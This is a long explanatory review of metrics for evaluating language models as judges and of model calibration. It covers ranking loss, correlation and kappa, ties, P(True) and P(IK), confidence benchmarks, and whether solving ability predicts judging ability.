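GPT-5's ranking loss of 0.080 is about 23% of the maximum possible loss. It does not mean that GPT-5 got 8% of pairs wrong. Random scores lose half of the average gap between two ratings, so their loss of 0.173 implies an average gap of about 0.35, which is the most a judge could lose.

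Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference to the ranking loss. It lowered Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The authors' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the authors wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do fairly well on both metrics just by recognising the style.

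The two kinds of metric do not always pick the same best judge. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 judges and found that the best by rank correlation was not the best by absolute error.

### How far the experts agree

A low loss means little unless other experts would give similar ratings. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques. Oesterheld's custom loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other experts, who rated 127 and 103 critiques, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, and GPT-5's losses were again a little above 0.20. So GPT-5, the best model of 2025, did worse than a second expert, but not by a wide margin.

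In a more careful test, four experts rated 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements and revised their ratings. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and many had come from different readings of the same text.

The experts' first ratings differed from the final average mainly in level. Their custom losses against that average ran from 0.081 to 0.127, but their ranking losses were only 0.007 to 0.024. GPT-5's losses were 0.169 and 0.068, respectively. The experts had an advantage, since their revised ratings went into the average, and GPT-5's ranking loss is very uncertain because there were so few critiques. Still, it seems that experts who disagree about whether a critique deserves 0.4 or 0.6 can usually agree on which of two critiques is better. Similarly, the authors noticed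 in their discussions of strength that raters who differed by less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale sometimes could give no concrete reason for the difference.

This is a reason to trust small differences in ranking loss more than small differences in custom loss, at least when there are enough pairs. The level of the scores still matters, though. Opus 4 gave 0.9 to a worthless critique, a mistake that none of the experts made.

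### What a correlation keeps and discards

The benchmark, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown and has a new headline metric. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, give its size as 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The score, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it, is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. For expert ratings $e_i$ and model ratings $s_i$, with averages $\bar e$ and $\bar s$, this correlation is

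$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each set of ratings, which removes any constant severity, and divides by the spreads, which removes any uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale. Only the order of the ratings and their relative spacing affect the result, so it is neither a pure ranking metric nor an approval metric.

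Suppose an expert rates four critiques 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and two judges rate them as follows.

| | Scores | Pairs in order | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.95 | all | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| Judge D | 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | all | 0.80 | 0.275 |

The two judges have the same pairwise accuracy and mean absolute error, but their correlations with the expert ratings differ. Judge C's score is always half the expert rating plus 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result recovers the expert rating exactly. Judge D needs a more complicated correction because it scores a mediocre critique as nearly excellent. Correlation is the relevant measure for a developer who plans to recalibrate a judge with a straight line, since the best line leaves a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the variance in the expert ratings unexplained.

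Unlike the original ranking loss, the LMCA correlation also compares critiques of different positions. It therefore includes positions with only one critique, and it penalises a judge that scores critiques about decision theory too low and those about ethics too high, even if the judge ranks the critiques of each position perfectly.

Because expert ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA, not 100. The best models were still well below that in August 2026, and the authors loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year later. LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of decision theory and a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. As of August 10, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 did better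 on many other benchmarks.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) still reports the older custom loss for models on 747 critiques from the dataset. Lower is better for the loss and higher is better for the correlation, so readers need to check which metric a published LMCA result uses.

Others have responded to the blind spot in correlation by adding a second test. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 judges compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. Three human experts did the same, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. The second test used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how often two raters give the same score, corrected for chance:

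$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. If they agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything about 0.3 too low. Its correlation with the experts might be 0.95, but its kappa would be 0.45.

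Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and 27 of the 36 judges were within one standard deviation of the human level or above it. If one accepts that cut-off, a correlation test alone would have wrongly passed the other nine. But the result depends heavily on the cut-off, and 33 of the 36 pass with a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, the usual one for statistical significance.

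In this setting, most judges that followed the experts' pattern also gave scores similar to the experts'. That may be because the task gives judges little room to be severe. The judge is given the correct answer, and an answer that matches it gets a score of 1.

### Harsher scores in nearly the human order

Debate speeches leave much more room for the two kinds of metric to pick different judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written.

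One measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, computed after replacing one human rater in a pair with the model. It counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The other was a version of Kendall's tau between the model's scores and the average human score. By both measures, models with at least 7 billion parameters generally did better than smaller ones.

The stronger models ordered speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, so kappa and tau sometimes gave different judges the higher score. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa but a lower tau than Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large. The smaller model's scores were distributed more like the human ones, which raises kappa even when the order is worse. Qwen-2.5-7B also beat GPT-4o on kappa. These kappas are fairly noisy because pairs of human raters had often scored few of the same speeches. Sternlicht and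 colleagues added tau partly for this reason.

Qwen-2.5-72B scored some groups of speeches much further below the human average than others. It gave the expert debaters' speeches about 4 on average, roughly the same as the human raters did. But it gave speeches written by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Adding a constant to all of Qwen's scores to correct the GPT-2 scores would make the expert debaters' scores too high.

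Qwen isn't obviously the one at fault here. An average of fifteen people's ratings rarely comes near 1 or 5, because individual extremes cancel out, while a single judge can use the whole scale. Sternlicht and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, along with the possibility that stronger judges are more decisive.

### When the scores tie

The level of a judge's scores can also make its ranking worse. A judge that rates nearly every answer highly gives many of them the same score near the top of the scale, so those scores don't show which answer is better.

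Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) studied this in *PADMÉ* using records of simulated customer-service conversations. They instructed an agent to behave well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, then paired records of the same task at different levels. Other models filtered out pairs where the intended difference didn't show. In a sample checked by people, the majority agreed with the intended order for 85% of the pairs that passed the filter.

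Each of 25 judges scored the records in 1,000 such pairs separately, from 0 to 1. A judge was correct only if it gave the better record a higher score, so ties counted as wrong. Tie rates ranged from 3.4% to 56.9%, and judges that tied more often tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.946). Accuracy also tended to be higher for judges that used more distinct scores (0.797) and lower for those that gave higher scores on average (−0.725). Chang and colleagues suggest that a harsh judge may have a longer list of expectations, which would help it notice small differences.

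The correlation with ties is partly built into the metric, because every tie directly lowers accuracy. Counting each tie as half correct, as AUROC does, gives a rather different comparison.

| Judge | Average score | Ties | Accuracy, ties wrong | Accuracy, ties half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.324 | 4.1% | 85.1% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.543 | 4.9% | 78.7% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.657 | 27.4% | 68.1% | 82% |
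| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.505 | 20.4% | 67.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.804 | 56.9% | 36.8% | 65% |

Opus 5 is still the best of these five and Qwen3 4B the worst, but the gap between them falls from 48 points to 22. Qwen3 4B looks worse than a coin toss under the strict rule, although it was right about 85% of the time when it expressed a preference. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, goes from more than ten points behind GPT-5.6 Sol to level with it.

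The better rule depends on what the user does after a tie. Chang and colleagues count ties as wrong because a judge that can't separate two records gives its user no useful signal. That is reasonable if the user needs a reason to prefer one record, but half credit is right if the user would pick one at random. Chang and colleagues also propose testing how the scoring format, such as a few fixed grades or a continuous scale, affects the number of ties.

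## Do larger and more accurate models know better when they are right?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study at Anthropic, suggested that larger and more accurate models mostly do know better when they are right. It had four models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, judge their own answers. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Studies of assistants published in 2026 found more mixed results. One difficulty is that a model that is usually right can look well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

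### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues measured two kinds of confidence. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a particular answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it tries.

The P(True) tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs and passages with a missing word. Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost every case. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

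The prompt also mattered. With a fixed prompt of six general examples, the largest model's scores separated its right and wrong answers well but were poorly calibrated, and almost all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Adding more examples from the task itself mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking it to judge one of them helped more with short answers than with programs and maths solutions.

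P(IK) required training, so the researchers added an output that turns a question into a probability and trained the model to match its own success rate on trivia. They sampled 30 answers to each question, so a question that the model got right 20 times had a target of two thirds. The trained model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text.

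Larger models were generally better at predicting their success on tasks they had not trained on, but even the largest had trouble. The table shows the largest model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included school maths.

| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
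| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model's probabilities distinguished the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but they were badly off. This looks like a failure of calibration rather than discrimination. On missing words, the model did poorly at both. It gave low probabilities to nearly every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would have had.

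P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what a particular model knows. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected what that model in particular knew, but the differences were small.

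Calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size, but across a large collection of tasks, a model's accuracy on a task did not noticeably correlate with its calibration there. On programming problems, variation among a model's answers was a worse guide to whether it could solve the problem when the model was larger, because larger models often wrote several different programs that were all correct.

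### Size and reasoning in commercial models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and each model answered every question three times. Three of the 15 are GPT-5 with different settings for how long it reasons. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and things that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models stated a probability with every answer. A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

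| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

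ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. By Brier score, their main measure, this is only just true, since it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and allowing for that makes their case stronger. A model that always stated its own overall accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.143 if it were as accurate as Gemini, and 0.182 if it were as accurate as Opus. Gemini's actual score is 28% below this benchmark and Opus's is 44% below. The human volunteer was right less often than either model but came in about 50% below.

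Larger models usually did better within a family. Each Claude Opus model had a lower Brier score than the Claude Sonnet model of the same generation, for example 0.103 against 0.145 for version 4.6. The GPT-5 results are less clear. More reasoning seemed to help up to the standard setting, but the small GPT-5 Nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5 at low reasoning. Scores also varied between runs by about as much as these gaps. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst of the 15 models, behind Google's older 2.5 models.

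Among models from different developers, size is a weak guide to how well a model knows when it is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a study of how well open models check their own answers, found no simple relation to size overall. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was more reliable than one with 1.5 billion, but a DeepSeek model with 8 billion was not similarly reliable.

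The evidence that extra reasoning improves calibration is weaker than the evidence that size does. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each estimate, the models also gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

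Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's estimates were also more accurate, typically off by about 23% compared with about 90% for Haiku, so Opus would have captured more true values even with ranges of the same width. Its higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it estimated its own uncertainty better.

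More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not reliably make them more likely to contain the truth. It improved some models' estimates, with GPT-5.2's typical error falling from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but there was no consistent trend across models. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its reasoning allowance and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions, and Hobor and colleagues found that the ones it did answer tended to be easier. Its typical error at that setting was only 5.9%, so it appeared to get worse with more reasoning.

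### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Most models were much too confident on logic problems from the US law school admissions test. But on science trivia and a school reading test, where accuracy was usually above 90%, every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident.

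Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. When questions get harder, the model becomes overconfident because its accuracy drops much more than its confidence, and when they get easier, it becomes underconfident.

Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual chance. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2%, while the actual chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%.

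Five of the models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, with average success rates of 54.2% and 52.8% (the best possible was 56.8%), but the reasoning models were much better calibrated. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of success averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models, and average ECE was 0.037 against 0.150.

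Some of this advantage may come from memory, since over 70% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed clear signs of familiarity with the life tables. But almost none of the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 did, and both models still had a lower ECE than any chat model. The comparison can't show that reasoning caused the advantage, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

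### Why accuracy flatters calibration scores

A model that is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every answer has the same fault as Cacioli's Model A. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score looks excellent at 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029.

A model that is right 70% of the time might give half of its answers a confidence of 0.9, with 90% of those right, and the other half 0.5, with 50% of those right. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is about 0.74, so a user can find most of its errors by checking the less confident half. Yet its Brier score is 0.17, almost six times that of the model whose confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

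The difference comes from the uncertainty term in the Brier score, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$. When models judge their own answers, the base rate $\bar{o}$ is the model's accuracy, so the term is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.029 for one that is right 97% of the time. The term is also small for a model that is nearly always wrong. In the 2022 experiments, Brier scores on programming did not improve with model size. Kadavath and colleagues explain that the smallest models almost always failed and could get a very good score by giving every answer a probability near zero.

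ECE has no uncertainty term, but accuracy still limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 97% of the time can't be more than three points too confident on average. On the law school questions used by Michael and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had an average confidence of 88.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 98.0%. But Llama was right 33.7% of the time and Gemini 96.5%, so their ECEs were 0.57 and 0.01. Gemini made only three mistakes in 86 questions, so its low ECE is weak evidence that it can notice its own mistakes.

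High accuracy increases a cautious model's expected calibration error (ECE). On the school reading test, OpenAI's o3 was right 97.7% of the time but had an average confidence of 75.6%, giving it an ECE of 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 83.8% of the time but had an ECE of 0.12, because its confidence happened to be closer to its accuracy.

Michael and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their six sets by having every model rate the same ready-made answers, which the prompt presented as the model's own. Of these answers, 52% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 95.7% and an ECE of 0.45, much worse than Llama-3.1-8B's 0.20. The best-calibrated model was o3, with an ECE of 0.02. Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than Llama on most of the other sets, but this did not make it more sceptical of wrong answers.

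### Confidence in an answer and confidence about a question

P(True) and P(IK) have different targets. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues call agreement with the first target *response calibration* and with the second *capability calibration*. The distinction matters because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

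Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model's answer to question $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of correct answers the model would give if it answered the question endlessly many times. For a confidence $s_i$, the two Brier scores are

$$\text{response} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - c_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{capability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \mu_i)^2$$

The ideal response confidence is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the ideal capability confidence is $\mu_i$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the model states $s_i$ before answering, its expected response error on a question is its capability error plus $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, and this second term stays the same whatever $s_i$ is. For example, a model that solves a problem on half of its attempts and says so has zero capability error but an expected response error of 0.25. Scoring advance predictions against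 single answers can therefore give a high error to a model that predicts its own success rate perfectly.

Using confidence in one answer to predict a model's general success on a question also causes errors. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\mu$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, or about 94% when $\mu$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 4. But if the first attempt is wrong, a perfect judge of that attempt gives it a confidence of 0, and a user who treats that 0 as the model's success rate will predict that every further attempt fails too.

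Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 competition maths problems. For the model Qwen3-8B, perfect response confidence predicted success with a mean squared error of 0.054 for a single attempt and 0.154 for 64 attempts. A simple predictor, trained to estimate $\mu$ from the model's internal activity, had errors of 0.047 for a single attempt and 0.013 for 64. Perfect response confidence was also worse than perfect capability confidence for deciding how many attempts to make at each problem. It would be of little practical use for that decision anyway, because the model has to make an attempt before anyone can judge the answer.

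A model's confidence about a question can't replace its confidence about each answer when a user wants to choose among several answers to that question, because it is the same for all of them.

Models are often poor at predicting whether they will solve a problem. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to state its chance of success. Its capability Brier score was 0.046 on easy school maths but 0.409 on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, which is worse than the 0.280 that random confidences would have scored. One would expect such a large gap from a model that is confident about nearly everything. The larger gpt-oss-20b did much better on AIME, at 0.058.

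In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at deciding when to hand a problem to a stronger system. They scored these decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. Before any special training, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 on maths. The larger models were better at maths but still tried to solve nearly everything. Training improved these decisions, so the models' size did not make poor scores inevitable.

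### What models believe about their general ability

A model's estimate of its overall capability need not match its confidence on particular questions. In early December 2026, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reported a quick experiment in which models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave about the same estimate as Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

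Variengien also let the models use the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates hardly changed. Most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. Without a system prompt identifying them, the models could identify their family but not their version or size. Variengien suggests that the models' beliefs about themselves may come mostly from text about earlier models, and less from solving hard tasks in training.

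A model can underestimate its general ability and still show the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on hard questions, because the two judgments draw on different information. It can rate an answer from the answer itself and the reasoning behind it, but to estimate its place on a scale of models, it needs information about which model it is or how it has performed.

Models can also underestimate their knowledge of single facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rate decisions, to find out whether a model already knows events that a researcher wants it to "predict". GPT-5 gave the right answer for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. Among the facts it said it did not know, it gave the right answer for 61%, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

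If all three figures cover the same questions, they imply that GPT-5 was right about nearly all of the facts it claimed to know. Its claims would then separate stronger from weaker knowledge quite well, but apply far too strict a standard for what counts as knowing.

### The errors that remain

As a model improves, it may stop making the errors that were easiest for it to detect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It gives 90% confidence to all 70 right answers, 50% to 20 of the wrong ones, and 90% to the other 10. A better version also gets the 20 questions with 50% confidence right, and gives 90% confidence to all 100 answers.

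| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.138 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The better version makes fewer mistakes and is better calibrated, but its confidence no longer helps find the mistakes that remain. This is because it has stopped making the errors it could recognise, not because it has become worse at recognising any particular error.

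Real models don't have to follow this extreme case. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Smaller models' answers were easier for every judge to sort into right and wrong, so better models seem to make errors that are harder to spot. But larger models were also better judges, and in these experiments they judged their own answers more accurately than smaller models judged theirs, despite the harder errors.

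Errors that a model makes consistently may be the hardest for it to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. After training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data. In other subjects, it tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest. Yax and colleagues therefore warn that this kind of training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general.

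## Does skill at solving problems make a model a good judge?

Models that solve more problems tend to be better judges, but judges often accept wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. Recent models also gain very little from checking their own work.

### Why solving might help, and why it might not

Suppose someone has 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 more and bakes 5 in a pie. A judge that works out that 17 are left can reject an answer of 11 without finding the mistake in it, but one that can't do the sum has to go by whether the answer looks convincing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, says they graded maths badly because they couldn't work out the correct answers.

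The opposing argument is that solving requires a search and checking doesn't. Solving a sudoku means finding a grid that fits, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can also solve problems by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference is the computation the search takes, and the P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid it.

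Zhang, Fu and Jin give an example in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026). GPT-4 gave the wrong value for $1/a + 1/b$ when told that $a + b = 7$ and $a^3 + b^3 = 42$. But when it saw a solution that used the formula for a sum of cubes to reach 21/43, it correctly judged every step to be right. As a judge, it only had to recognise the formula rather than think of it. This is weak evidence that a model can judge problems it can't solve, though. GPT-4 accepted most correct solutions and rarely identified the first wrong step in flawed ones, so it might have accepted a wrong solution just as readily.

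Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. To check an answer about who wrote a particular book, a model needs the same fact it would need to answer the question itself.

### How closely verdicts follow solving

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the link between solving and judging question by question. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks, including maths, college-level multiple choice and writing. They then judged the answers that three other, generally weaker models gave to the same questions.

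Better solvers were usually better judges, and every judge did much better on the questions it had solved. On MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice set, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on the others. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

A judge that accepted every answer could get the same two figures, so they aren't strong evidence that solving helps. Accepting everything gives an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers are correct, and 33% if 20% are. Questions that one model can solve tend to be solvable by other models too, so the answers to them are more often correct. The judges did lean towards accepting. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

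Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge solves it, $J$ be 1 if the judge's verdict is right, and $A$ be 1 if the answer it judges is correct. Then

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. Over eleven judges and three tasks, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5.

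Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to solve, which seems too strong. The ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can't reach 1 when the outcomes differ in frequency. For example, if a judge solves 97% of questions and gives the right verdict on 90%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.53, even if every question it fails to solve leads to a wrong verdict. Several of their judges solved nearly all the school maths problems, so low correlations on that task are weak evidence of independence. The low correlations on MMLU-Pro, where the models failed many more questions, are more convincing.

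The link between solving and judging is stronger when different models are compared. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and judge each other's solutions. They scored the judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a model that accepts everything scores only 50%. Better solvers were clearly better judges overall, but the relationship depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in other subjects it hardly rose with solving skill.

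A judge's own attempt at a solution can also mislead it. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves to compare answers, and reject a correct answer because theirs is wrong. When the judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a solving mistake 39.1% of the time.

### Knowledge that the judge doesn't use

The most telling cases in Lin and colleagues' data are wrong answers to questions the judge had solved. The judge had what it needed to reject these answers, yet on MMLU-Pro even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on them. A judge may sometimes solve a multiple-choice question by luck, but probably not often enough to explain such low scores.

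One reason is that the answer can sway the judge. In the 2023 study, judges prompted to solve the problem before grading still often made exactly the same mistake as the answer. The study's remedy was to have the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer, then include that solution in the grading prompt as a reference.

When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the partial correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average, and it was then above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases.

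A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging. If a question has only two possible answers and a judge accepts only the answer that matches its own, its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. The correlation is then perfect, however bad the judge is. This may partly explain why the increase was largest on the writing task, which uses human preferences as its standard. On that task, eight of the eleven correlations rose above 0.8.

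On MMLU-Pro, having a judge write its own reference answer improved its verdicts only if it could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between tasks. The reference helps a strong judge apply its knowledge, but it makes a weak judge penalise correct answers that differ from the reference.

Proofs are another example of unused knowledge, since they have no final answer to compare. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller gap than one might expect given how much better frontier models are at solving such problems. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs.

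Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. In other cases it supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof, so its ability to solve the problem interfered with its judging. One prompt that Naik and colleagues developed uses this ability by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

With twelve different prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs on at least one attempt. A second query checked whether the error it described matched a known one, to make sure it wasn't just rejecting everything. The model could therefore recognise most of the errors, but this doesn't show that it was a good judge, because a user doesn't know in advance which prompt to believe. With some of the prompts, the model rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

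### What a model gains from judging its own answers

A model that is usually right can give mostly accurate verdicts by accepting all its own answers, but such verdicts don't help anyone choose between them. The *generation-verification gap* avoids this problem by measuring how much the verdicts improve the answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as follows:

1. Have a model give many answers to the same question. (They used 128.)
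2. Have a judge, which may be the same model, score every answer.
3. Give each answer a weight based on its score. In the simplest version, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0.
4. Subtract the accuracy of all the answers from the weighted accuracy.

In their example, someone earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Three of five answers correctly say $10, so the accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two correct answers and one wrong one. Two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 66.7% − 60%, or 6.7 points.

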